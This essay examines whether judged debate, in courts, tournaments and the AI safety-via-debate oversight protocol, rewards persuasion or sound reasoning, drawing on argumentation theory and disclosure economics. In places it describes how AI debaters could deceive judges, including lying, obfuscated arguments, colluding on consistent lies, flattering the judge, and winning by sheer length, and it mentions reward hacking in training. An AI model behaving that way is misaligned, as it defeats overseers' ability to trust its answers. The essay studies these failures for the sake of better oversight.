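# Does judged debate reward persuasion over sound reasoning?

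## How a judged debate works and what a judge can reward

In a judged debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. Courts have long worked this way, and so do student debating tournaments. Since 2018, AI researchers have also studied judged debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. In all of these settings, the more persuasive side may not be the one that reasons better, and the judge may reward either.

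### A trial, a tournament and an AI protocol

Every judged debate has a question, two sides, an order of turns, a judge and a reward for winning. Debates differ mostly in who chooses the sides and what the judge should look for.

In a trial, the dispute supplies the question and the sides, since one party accuses or sues and the other answers. Freedman's *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* briefly defines an adversary system as one in which each side presents its own version of the facts and the law to a neutral decision-maker, who mostly listens and then rules on who gets what. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought it better to start from the parties' right to argue than from the office of judge, because livestock shows also have judges but don't guarantee owners a chance to argue. A court assures each party an opportunity to present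 proofs and reasoned arguments, and Fuller inferred that its decision must therefore meet a test of reason, which we do not ask of an election or a barter. He also saw that some problems do not suit this process. If a court had to assign football players to their positions, moving one player would change the case for all the others, and the parties would have no clear issue to argue about.

Tournaments assign sides at random, so a speaker may well have to defend a position she thinks is false. Under the *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), organisers announce the motion and the draw 15 minutes before the debate. Four teams of two, two teams to a side, then give seven-minute speeches in a fixed order. Judges assess "how persuasive teams are according to the rules", not whether the motion is true. They consider whether arguments were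 logically persuasive, but can also take off-putting features of style into account.

The AI version comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI. Its basic game has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
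5. The game is zero-sum: each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction, and their example is that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing".

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's feeling of certainty is not a reason to stop. The judge might have been sure of Bali after Bob's first answer, having forgotten about passports, and sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, having never heard of expedited service. The agents follow a single line of argument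 rather than going through beaches, February temperatures and everything else that bears on a holiday. An agent that drops its line halfway and proposes Hawaii should lose.

This differs from courts and tournaments in a few ways. Both agents may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. Exposing one flaw is enough to win, whereas tournament judges penalize debaters for every opposing argument they leave unanswered. The two agents should be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and colleagues get this balance by having one model play both sides. The debates are used to train the model, which can afterwards answer questions without a debate.

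### Why anyone would train an AI system this way

People can supervise some tasks by demonstrating them and others by rating the results. For example, someone who couldn't control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip can still see whether it did one. Rating becomes unreliable when people cannot assess an answer even after seeing it. Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method will teach a model to sound truthful without being so. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

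Debate brings in a second expert with a motive to find the first one's mistakes. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by the program AlphaZero is good, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score is easy to count. Whether arguments in ordinary language work like this depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

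Google DeepMind has since trained a model on a version of the game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model both write solutions to mathematics problems and criticise them, with a smaller model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers chose a weaker judge because a developer might plausibly use its previous model to supervise the training of the next.

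### What the judge can and cannot see

Judges in these debates don't observe directly whether an answer is correct, so an instruction to reward the most useful true thing becomes, in practice, an instruction to reward what seems true and useful after both sides have spoken. In their experiment, Michael and colleagues scored the judge on the logarithm of the probability she finally gave to the correct answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. They scored each debater on the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, so a debater defending a wrong answer still scored better by convincing her.

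What makes a debater believed is persuasiveness: an argument's tendency to move the judge towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Kenton and colleagues ran into a crude example in early trials. With no word limit the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A sound argument, by contrast, has true premises that do support its conclusion. Alice's argument that the passport will not arrive, so Bali is out, is sound if no faster service exists. If one does exist, a premise is false and the argument fails, but it is exactly as persuasive as before to a judge who has not heard of it. (Argumentation theorists also ask whether an exchange is *reasonable*, which concerns how the arguers conduct it.)

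Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge reaches the correct answer. Measuring it requires an answer key, which is why experimenters like reading-comprehension questions and mathematics, and why accuracy is so hard to establish for courts. High accuracy can also mislead. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) considers a hypothetical judge who believes whatever a single AI adviser tells it. The adviser in the paper chose the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would look very accurate while providing no oversight, and it would still believe the adviser if the adviser turned dishonest.

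### What a debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little unless we know how accurate the judge would have been without it. The simplest comparison is the direct-answer baseline, in which the judge answers without hearing any argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, make a similar comparison by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. The first answer records the judge's prior belief.

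The other common comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single consultant argues for one answer, unopposed, and the judge may ask questions. In the original design, a coin toss decides whether the consultant defends the correct answer or the wrong one, to simulate the worst case of relying on feedback from raters who cannot tell which is correct. Half of the time, then, the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede this about their own comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Two variants are fairer. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In double consultancy, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses, two experts write their cases independently and the judge reads both,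 so any further gain from debate must come from the experts answering each other.

Experimenters also have to put the judge at a disadvantage, which they do in two main ways. One is information asymmetry, where the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues had debaters read a science-fiction story and showed the judge only the short quotations the debaters picked out, on average at most 1.8% of the story per round. Because the stories were fiction, the judges could hardly know the answers beforehand, and in 91% of the debates they started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. The other way is a capability gap, where the debaters are more able than the judge but both see the same evidence. In one pairing tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the debater could solve 62.5% of a set of visual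 logic puzzles and the judge 12.5%, though both could see every puzzle in full.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they were using an information gap, where the debaters know more than the judge, as a stand-in for a capability gap, where the debaters reason better than the judge. The stand-in is imperfect. When a debater quotes the decisive sentence from a story the judge can't see, the judge gains a piece of evidence and may become more accurate for that reason alone. With a capability gap, the judge already has all the evidence, and the debate has to help the judge understand it. That is closer to the situation people would face with an AI system smarter than themselves.

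### Skill can matter while truth still wins

People who argue about judged debate often run two questions together. Does skill at persuading change verdicts? And are verdicts more often right than wrong? The answer to both can be yes. A toy model, invented here purely for illustration and fitted to no data, shows how:

P(correct verdict) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + s + b))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. The variable t is how much being right adds to a side's chances, s is the honest side's skill minus the other side's, and b is the judge's initial lean towards the right answer.

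With t = 1 and b = 0, evenly matched debaters (s = 0) produce a correct verdict 73% of the time. Accuracy falls to 50% if the honest side is one unit weaker (s = −1) and to 27% if it is two units weaker (s = −2), so a skilled enough debater can win with the false side more often than not. If two debaters are one unit apart in skill and a coin toss decides which one gets the true side, accuracy is 88% when the better debater gets it and 50% when the worse one does. Skill therefore shifts accuracy by 38 percentage points, but the judge is still right in 69% of debates overall.

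So better advocates can win more often even when most verdicts are right, and skill can do harm even when accuracy is 69%. Verdicts are least reliable when t is close to zero (at t = 0, the coin toss leaves accuracy at exactly 50%) or when the more skilled advocates tend to argue the wrong side, for example because the party with the weaker case can pay for the better lawyer. A prejudiced judge also does damage. With b = −1, truth's whole advantage only brings the odds back to even.

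In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. That is a rise of about 0.66 in the model's units, from −0.35 to +0.31, which gives a rough sense of scale. I would not rely much on 0.66 as an estimate of t, even though the same AI model argued both sides. That figure averages over judges with opposite prior beliefs, and an AI model trained to be truthful may argue worse for a falsehood, which would count as s.

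The model also treats t and s as separate, but they may be related. A more skilled honest debater may find a decisive flaw that a weaker one would miss, and a more skilled liar may hide it. When one system plays both sides and improves, s stays near zero, so any change in accuracy has to come through t. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues measured something close to t. They gave each debater two Elo ratings (the scale used for playing strength in chess), one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Every debater was rated higher when defending the correct answer. But on tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters, the gap between the two ratings did not clearly widen as debaters grew more persuasive.

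Some people think judged debate gives truth an advantage, others think it rewards the better persuader, and a third group wants to replace it with joint inquiry, in which the participants look for the answer together. They disagree about whether an honest debater can always expose a false argument, whether human judges decide on the merits, whether AI debate makes judges more accurate, and what AI debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning.

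## What argumentation theory means by reasoned and reasonable discourse

A judge who wants to reward the better reasoning has to decide what makes reasoning better. Argumentation theorists, who study how people use reasons to convince each other, have disagreed about this for decades. Much of the disagreement is over the words *rational* and *reasonable*, which most people use interchangeably.

In *Argumentation and communicative practices*, van Eemeren and Andone call people rational if they use reasoning, and reasonable if they use it appropriately. The distinction comes from Frans van Eemeren, who founded the Amsterdam school of argumentation theory with Rob Grootendorst. By "appropriately" he means in a way suited to resolving a difference of opinion on its merits. A lawyer who skillfully builds a tight case from half the evidence is rational but not reasonable, because she isn't helping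 anyone find out whether her client did it.

The distinction also applies to what people say. Discourse is reasoned if it backs its claims with reasons, regardless of how good they are or how the speaker uses them. It is also reasonable if it uses those reasons in a way that meets shared standards for testing a claim critically, so the lawyer's closing speech may be reasoned throughout and still not be reasonable.

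### The same words in other hands

Authors disagree on what "reasonable" and "rational" mean. *Delineating The Reasonable And Rational For Humans* (2014) reviews a range of authors and concludes that many treat the two words as synonyms or define them for a single work only. *Public Reason And The Political Character Of Reasonableness* (1998) distinguishes them differently from van Eemeren: rational people pursue their own interests intelligently, and reasonable people limit that pursuit where fair terms of cooperation require it. In this sense, an AI debater that does whatever maximises its chance of winning is perfectly rational, but it has no motive to be reasonable in a zero-sum game unless the judge supplies one.

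Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher who helped to revive the study of rhetoric in the 1950s, separated the rational from the reasonable more sharply than van Eemeren does. *Delineating The Reasonable And Rational For Humans* quotes passages in which he links the rational to mathematical reason, which grasps necessary relations. For him, a reasonable person follows common sense and looks for what everyone should accept, and a rule that is reasonable in one situation can be ridiculous in another. The rational and the reasonable usually agree, but when faithfully applying a system leads to a conclusion nobody can accept, Perelman thought it could be reasonable to reject that conclusion. A court that departs from the letter of a statute to avoid an absurd result would be reasonable in his sense, even if the literal reading were logically flawless. This conflict doesn't arise for van Eemeren, who treats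 being reasonable as one way of using reason.

Perelman's account needs an audience, because somebody has to find the conclusion unacceptable. Christopher Tindale, a later theorist, builds on Perelman's idea of a *universal audience*. The speaker starts from the actual listeners and imagines them able to stand back from their own perspectives and prejudices. An argument is reasonable if these imagined listeners would accept it, and Tindale expects them to reject manipulation once they notice it. As Hansen (2024) explains in *Argumentation*, Tindale lets the situation determine which logical standards apply, rather than fixing them in advance with a general code.

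The difficulty is that speakers have to imagine the universal audience themselves. *Reasonableness Rather Than Rationality* (1998) points out that speakers have no direct access to their hearers' minds, so the universal audience is as much their own projection as any other audience. In a judged debate, the audience may be a single judge. A debater who asks what this judge would accept when reasoning at her best could well be aiming at the truth, but may give a speech very similar to that of a debater who is only trying to win and asks what she will accept today.

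### A code of conduct for arguments

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wanted standards that don't depend on who is listening. Their theory, *pragma-dialectics*, centres on an ideal exchange called a critical discussion. One party, the protagonist, defends a standpoint. The other, the antagonist, doubts it, and together they try to establish whether it can withstand criticism. Hardly any real conversations follow this model, but analysts can use it as a standard for judging real arguments.

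A critical discussion has four stages, which are easy to see in Alice and Bob's argument about the holiday:

1. In the confrontation stage, the disagreement comes into the open. Alice claims that Bali is impossible and Bob does not accept this.
2. In the opening stage, they settle who has to defend what, and what they both take for granted, such as that the traveller has no passport yet.
3. In the argumentation stage, Alice gives her reasons and Bob criticises them.
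4. In the concluding stage, they decide whether her claim has survived.

Ten rules govern these stages. Breaking any of them is a fallacy because it hinders resolving the disagreement on its merits. Some matter especially in contests, including the burden of proof rule, which requires a party who advances a standpoint to defend it if the other party asks. An antagonist who merely doubts has nothing to prove, but in a judged debate the two sides usually assert opposing answers, so both have something to defend, and replying "prove me wrong" evades that duty. However, Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2015), in *A Procedural View of Critical Reasonableness*, see no sense in making a protagonist defend a standpoint again if he has already defended it successfully against the same antagonist from the same starting points.

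The rules also require a party to attack only the standpoint that the other party has actually advanced, and to defend a standpoint only with arguments that bear on it. For example, Bob can't defend his position on passports by making a correct but irrelevant point about beaches.

Finally, the parties have to accept the outcome. If the defence fails, the protagonist withdraws the standpoint, and if it succeeds, the antagonist withdraws the doubt. The logicians Barth and Krabbe, whom *Reasonableness Rather Than Rationality* quotes, made this a test of rationality. In their view, someone who loses a discussion is irrational only if they refuse to admit it.

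Judged debate fits this last rule badly. A tournament speaker who loses a round isn't expected to change her mind about the position, which the organisers assigned to her, and the judge decides the outcome. Pragma-dialecticians distinguish *resolving* a disagreement, which takes a critical discussion, from merely *settling* it. *Reasonableness Rather Than Rationality* counts refereeing as a way of settling, along with tossing a coin and intimidation. That seems too harsh to apply to every judged debate. In politics, rivals rarely expect to convince each other, and pragma-dialecticians treat the voters as the people whose doubts the speakers have to resolve. We could treat a judge the same way. The debate then resolves a disagreement if the merits of the arguments change her mind, and only settles it if she changes her mind for some other reason.

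The same work raises a further problem, which is that the rules apply only to people who are trying to resolve a disagreement. A debater who breaks one on purpose shows that he is doing something else, perhaps arguing purely to win (theorists call this eristic), and he can say that the rules for critical discussion don't apply to him. In a judged contest, the organisers can address this by writing the rules into the judge's instructions and letting her penalise anyone who breaks them. But debaters then have a reason to follow only the rules she will notice them breaking.

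Ordinary judges would probably find such instructions fair. In experiments, Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels found that ordinary arguers accepted the standards behind the rules tested. Still, it is much easier to agree that caricature is unfair than to spot a caricature of a position one doesn't understand.

### Trying to win within the rules

Early pragma-dialectics concentrated on reasonableness and left out the wish to win. In the 1990s van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser added that wish to the theory through the concept of *strategic manoeuvring*. They assumed that with every move, arguers aim both to win the audience's acceptance and to stay within the bounds of reasonableness. These aims often conflict.

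Van Eemeren and Andone describe three aspects of manoeuvring: which point the arguer selects, how she adapts it to the audience, and how she presents it. Alice can do all three without committing a fallacy. She selects a point when she picks the passport out of everything she could have said about Bali. If she knows the traveller hates paperwork, she can adapt the point to him by dwelling on the forms. She can present it by describing him stranded at the airport desk instead of quoting a processing time.

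The manoeuvre becomes a fallacy, or *derails*, when it breaks a rule of critical discussion. If Alice tells the judge that Bob promised a passport within two days when he said two weeks, she is attacking a standpoint he never advanced. If she asserts that the passport will be late and challenges Bob to prove otherwise, she is shifting the burden of proof.

Omission is harder to assess. Selecting favourable points is part of ordinary manoeuvring, and in a debate the opponent is expected to supply the rest. But if the opponent doesn't know the omitted points, the judge never hears them, and it is not obvious that anyone has broken a rule.

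Whether a move counts as derailing also depends on the occasion. Van Eemeren and Andone mention Dima Mohammed's study of Question Time in the British House of Commons, where the Prime Minister may respond to a critical question by accusing the questioner of inconsistency. Mohammed set out conditions that separate sound accusations of this kind from fallacious ones. Andone studied political interviews in which the interviewer accuses a politician of contradicting an earlier statement. The politician can rephrase one of the two statements, which can keep the discussion going even when the inconsistency seems undeniable.

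Even a speaker who cares only about winning has to seem reasonable. Van Eemeren and Andone give the example of two rivals in an electoral debate, who may be more interested in impressing the audience than in being reasonable. Others will take their discussion seriously only if it at least seems reasonable. This makes a judge's job harder, because a skilled debater's fallacies will look like fair moves.

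### Does fair conduct justify the conclusion?

Harvey Siegel and John Biro have objected to pragma-dialectics since the early 1990s. They defend an *epistemic* theory, which holds that a good argument is one that gives us good reason to believe its conclusion, and they deny that fair conduct can substitute for good reasons.

In *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism*, Siegel and Biro (2006) imagine two white racists discussing whether to vote for a black candidate. One intends to because the candidate reminds him of his father. The other points to what they both think about the abilities of black people, and the first changes his mind. They have resolved their difference without either breaking a rule they both accept. But the first racist's new belief rests on a prejudice, so it is unjustified.

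Christoph Lumer, another epistemic theorist, generalizes the complaint by arguing that because the rules are not tied to epistemological standards, people who follow them may come to share beliefs that are false or unjustified. His paper *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics* also lists the criticism that discussants need not believe what they claim. Anyone who accepts judged debate has to accept that practice, since tournaments depend on letting debaters argue for claims they don't believe.

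Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, replies for the Amsterdam school that a critical discussion tests a standpoint, and that nobody claims to have justified a standpoint that survives. The test covers the quality of the reasoning, including whether the inference is valid. When speakers leave premises unstated, as they usually do, the parties reconstruct the argument and ask whether this type of argument is admissible in the discussion and whether the speaker has applied it correctly. If both parties overlook a flaw, they have reached only a *quasi-resolution*, which somebody usually discovers in hindsight or from outside the discussion.

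This answers cases in which the parties reason badly, but the two racists start from false beliefs that they share. Garssen replies that no theory of argumentation has criteria for infallibly identifying true beliefs. He thinks that whether a starting point is true lies outside argumentation theory, and that we will often have to ask experts in the relevant field.

Pragma-dialecticians avoid talk of justification because they follow Karl Popper's critical rationalism, which holds that we can criticise claims but never positively justify them. On this view, anyone who tries to justify a claim definitively must also justify the justification, and so ends up in an infinite regress, in a circle, or at an arbitrary stopping point. Philosophers call this the Münchhausen trilemma. Siegel and Biro reply that it troubles only people who want certainty. A dated receipt, for instance, would be good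 evidence that the traveller applied for his passport on Monday, and we would need evidence for the receipt only if someone challenged it.

Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, then uses Popper's view against Garssen. If there are no good positive reasons, surviving a test is no reason to accept a standpoint, and failing one is no reason to reject it, because that would also have to be a good reason. So it is hard to see why anyone should bother with the test.

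Siegel's argument looks strong against Popper but weaker against the rules, because a judge can use them without being a Popperian. There is more reason to accept a claim that a capable critic has tried and failed to refute than one that nobody has examined. How much more depends on how likely the critic was to find a flaw if there was one.

The remaining objection is that the test is only as good as its starting points. In an earlier reply, *A pragma-dialectical response to objectivist epistemic challenges* (2010), Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar wrote that the theory examines standpoints "in the light of particular sets of starting points", which the disputants themselves create. In *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, Siegel and Biro treated this as conceding their main point. It is a serious limitation for a judge who has to get the facts right. If one AI model plays both sides, as in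 the design by Irving and colleagues, the two debaters probably share many of their false beliefs, and neither has much reason to challenge a premise that both accept. The judge could notice the quasi-resolution, as Garssen's outsider does, but the proposal assumes that she knows less than the debaters.

### One dispute, four speeches

An invented case helps distinguish the standards. A hundred guests attend a wedding, and 30 fall ill that night. A judge must decide whether the caterer's chicken made them ill. The actual cause was the ice in the drinks, but nobody involved knows this. Of the 80 guests who ate the chicken, 24 fell ill. Of the 20 who didn't eat it, 6 fell ill.

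In this hypothetical example, the same judge hears each of the following speeches on its own. She is attentive, has no training in statistics, and suspects the chicken from the start.

The first speaker blames the chicken. "Twenty-four of the thirty people who fell ill ate it. Inspectors fined this caterer last year because his fridge was too warm. If the chicken was safe, let him prove it. Until he does, the answer is yes." Both facts are true, and the judge finds the speech convincing. But the speaker knows that the other six did not eat the chicken, and does not mention them. The omission might pass as manoeuvring, but the demand that the caterer prove his innocence breaks the burden of proof rule, so the speech is reasoned but not reasonable. It is also unsound, because its true premises don't support the conclusion. Most of the guests ate the chicken, so most of the sick would have eaten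 it whatever the cause.

The second speaker also blames the chicken. "I have to show that the chicken did it. The caterer says that he cooked it through, and I have no evidence against that. But the laboratory found salmonella in the leftovers, and cooked meat can pick it up from a dirty board. If the laboratory is wrong, so am I." The laboratory had swapped two samples. The speaker has accepted her burden of proof, reported her opponent fairly and said what would refute her, so the speech is reasonable, but a false premise makes it unsound. The judge believes her. An epistemic theorist would find little fault with either of them, since a laboratory report is normally a good reason for a belief. But justified beliefs can be false, so a judge who adopted the epistemic standard would also have got this case wrong.

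The third speaker defends the chicken. "Eighty guests ate the chicken, and 24 of them fell ill. Twenty guests didn't eat it, and 6 of them fell ill. Three in ten fell ill either way, so the chicken made no difference." The argument is sound, even if figures from a hundred guests cannot prove the conclusion, and it is also reasonable. But the judge compares 24 with 6, sees four times as many sick people among the chicken eaters, and still suspects the chicken.

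The fourth speaker also defends the chicken. He puts a hand on the caterer's shoulder and looks at the judge for a while. "It was not the chicken," he says. "It was not. Please don't do this to him." He gives no reason to think the chicken was safe. His speech is an appeal to pity, which pragma-dialecticians count as a fallacy, but it moves the judge, who clears the caterer.

| Speech | Reasoned | Reasonable | Sound | Effective | Verdict |
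|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected facts, shifted burden | yes | no | no | yes | wrong |
| Fair conduct, false premise | yes | yes | no | yes | wrong |
| Comparison of illness rates | yes | yes | yes | no | wrong |
| Appeal to pity | no | no | no | yes | right |

The only correct verdict follows the only speech that gives no reason. The case shows that a debate can reach the truth without good argument and miss it despite good argument. It was built to produce this result, so it can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

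Hansen usefully describes how the last two speeches differ. He distinguishes a *probative* level of arguing, on which people exchange arguments and criticisms, from a *psychological* level, on which they affect the climate in which others receive those arguments. Laughing or raising an eyebrow works on the psychological level, as does the row of books an expert chooses as the background for a television interview from home. The man with his hand on the caterer's shoulder is arguing only on the psychological level.

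Hansen doesn't regard the psychological level as cheating, however, and warns that people may stubbornly resist a good argument if the speaker neglects it. Skill at presentation can therefore help a true answer as well as a false one. For example, the defender of the chicken could have drawn ten guests with chicken on their plates and ten without, and crossed out three in each group. That would have been strategic manoeuvring well within the rules, and it might have changed the verdict. If she had told this judge only that "the risk ratio is 1", she would arguably have broken the pragma-dialectical rule against unclear language.

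### What a judge may be rewarding

A judge told to reward good argument could apply any of these standards and believe she had followed the instruction. If she rewards whoever gives reasons, three of the four speakers qualify, including the one who hid the six sick guests. This standard has very little to do with truth, because tournament speakers find reasons for whichever side they are assigned.

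Soundness is the standard most closely tied to truth, but the judge can't apply it just by reading the debate. To find fault with the salmonella speech, she would have had to retest the leftovers. Some debate experiments hide the evidence from the judge, so she can't make this kind of check.

Reasonable conduct is easier to assess, because a judge who doesn't know the answer can often still see whether a speaker dodged the burden of proof, distorted what the other side said, or changed the subject. This makes it an attractive criterion for judges. Reasonable conduct leads to true answers when the shared starting points are true and each side has an opponent who can notice its mistakes. If either condition fails, a judge can score the conduct accurately and still endorse a false answer.

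Effectiveness is only as reliable a guide to the truth as the judge is. Most contests nevertheless reward it, including the WUDC tournaments and the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Debaters in these contests have an incentive to be reasonable, or to look for sound arguments, only to the extent that doing so persuades the judge.

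## The view that debate gives truth an advantage

People who trust judged debate believe that a false case has weaknesses that a true one lacks, and that an opponent who wants to win will expose them. They can believe this without thinking that judges are hard to fool.

### Aristotle and Mill

Aristotle held in *Rhetoric* that true things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, because they are practically always easier to prove and easier to believe. If a court reached the wrong verdict, he blamed the speakers who should have won. He therefore thought honest people should study rhetoric and even learn to argue both sides of a question, so that they would see the facts more clearly and could answer anyone who argued unfairly. He was optimistic because he believed that people have a good enough instinct for truth and usually arrive at it, but he asserted this more than he argued for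 it.

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill gave a reason for hearing opponents: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." A person may have good reasons that nobody has refuted, but if he doesn't know the reasons on the other side, he has no ground for preferring either opinion. According to *Mill and Freedom of Expression*, Mill recommended the practice of Cicero, who claimed to study his opponents' arguments more carefully than his own. Mill's argument shows why a judge should hear both sides, but it doesn't show that she will then choose the right one.

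### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving and colleagues condensed the view into the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical matter. The reasoning behind it has four premises:

1. A false answer needs a false step somewhere in the argument for it.
2. A capable opponent can find that step.
3. The judge can check the step once the opponent has pointed it out.
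4. An opponent who wants to win will point it out.

The clearest example supporters give is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 32 primes below 128, when there are really 31. Bob makes her split the count, and she says there are 18 below 64 and 14 from 64 upwards. The first figure is right, so the second must be wrong, and Bob makes her split the upper half too. Each time, she has to put her extra prime in one half or the other. After seven splits, she is claiming that a single number, say 95, is prime. The judge divides it by 5 and Bob wins. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough, and the judge would still only have to do some addition and test one number.

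All four premises hold here. Two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total, so there must be a false step. Bob can find it if he can count primes, the judge can check it, and Bob has no reason to keep quiet.

Irving and colleagues also devised a game that is closer to ordinary argument. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green above or below that spot. Bob has to make each new lie fit the rest of the picture, while Alice can simply describe what she sees. If she states the colour of a pixel and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel to prove her wrong, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The researchers found lying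 extremely difficult, but they played the game only informally.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test with a computer judge that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. An honest program and a lying program took turns revealing pixels, six in total. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge picked the correct digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest program won 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its story, and 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Committing the liar to one claim therefore helped a great deal. But the programs could only choose which pixels to show and could not misreport them, so the results apply more to selective evidence than to false statements.

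### Where the premises could fail

A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so every argument for a false answer has a false premise or a bad inference. But many arguments combine weak pieces of evidence, each of which can be true even if the conclusion is false. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack any point they have overstated. It is less clear how a judge would tell that a debater had overstated the combined weight of 20 points.

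The dispute over whether an honest debater can always expose a false argument is mostly about whether a capable opponent can find the false step. Irving and colleagues suggest matching the debaters in strength. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But equal strength may not be enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory assumed the honest debater could carry out exponentially many steps of computation. A liar might also use an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can locate the error.

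Whether human judges decide on the merits depends on whether they can check the single step that a debate narrows to. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The debate narrows until she has to deny a single inference: free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, so free functors are unique. The judge can see that this follows without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy and left open whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. Experiments on whether AI debate makes judges more accurate also test whether judges can check such steps, often with a weaker AI model as the judge.

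Finally, an opponent will point out a false step only if that is the best way to win. Because the game is zero-sum, Bob gains from any damage to Alice's case. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply in advance, so under that scheme the two could collude on lies that sounded consistent. The judge also has to punish lies, and in the original proposal she automatically votes against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule, although they noted that if lies are easier to refute than the truth, the rule implies that the best debaters should never lie. Without the rule, AI debaters rewarded for winning may learn that flattering the judge wins more votes than correcting an opponent.

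### Opponents who disclose what the other side hides

Economists have studied a version of debate in which participants can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties reveals everything a decision-maker needs to know.

Suppose a judge has to set a compensation payment between £0 and £100. The claimant wants a high payment and the defendant a low one, and both have documents that prove the right figure. If neither shows her anything, she will award £60. If the right figure is £80, the claimant produces the documents, and if it is £40, the defendant does. Both keep quiet only if the right figure is £60, in which case her award is correct. She doesn't need to trust either of them or know anything about the case, because any mistaken award hurts one party, who can prove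 that it is mistaken.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, describe the general result. If, whatever the truth is, one of the parties wants it known, then the only equilibrium is full disclosure. (An equilibrium is a situation in which no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.)

If only the claimant has the documents, the outcome depends on the judge. A shrewd judge treats the claimant's silence as evidence of a low figure, because he would have shown her a high one. A naive judge awards £60 to a silent claimant who is owed £40. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and that it is not generally enough for other decision-makers. For example, two claimants who both wanted a large payment would both hide a low figure. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed,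 competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and sophistication. This makes the result attractive for AI oversight, where the judge may have neither.

The most important condition is that the judge can verify the evidence. If both parties could forge documents, the judge might receive two conflicting sets and would again have to decide whom to believe. In experiments where the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, genuine quotations from the text serve the same purpose as the documents. Disclosure alone helps much less when the judge is less capable than the debaters but already has the evidence.

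The parties also have to be able to expose each other. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies, each of which can either reveal how well its own drug works for each customer or reveal nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work well for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one reveals how well its drug works, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both do, each sells to 34%. So neither does, although both would gain if both did. If each could also reveal how well its rival's drug worked, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Debaters who see the same evidence can expose each other in this way.

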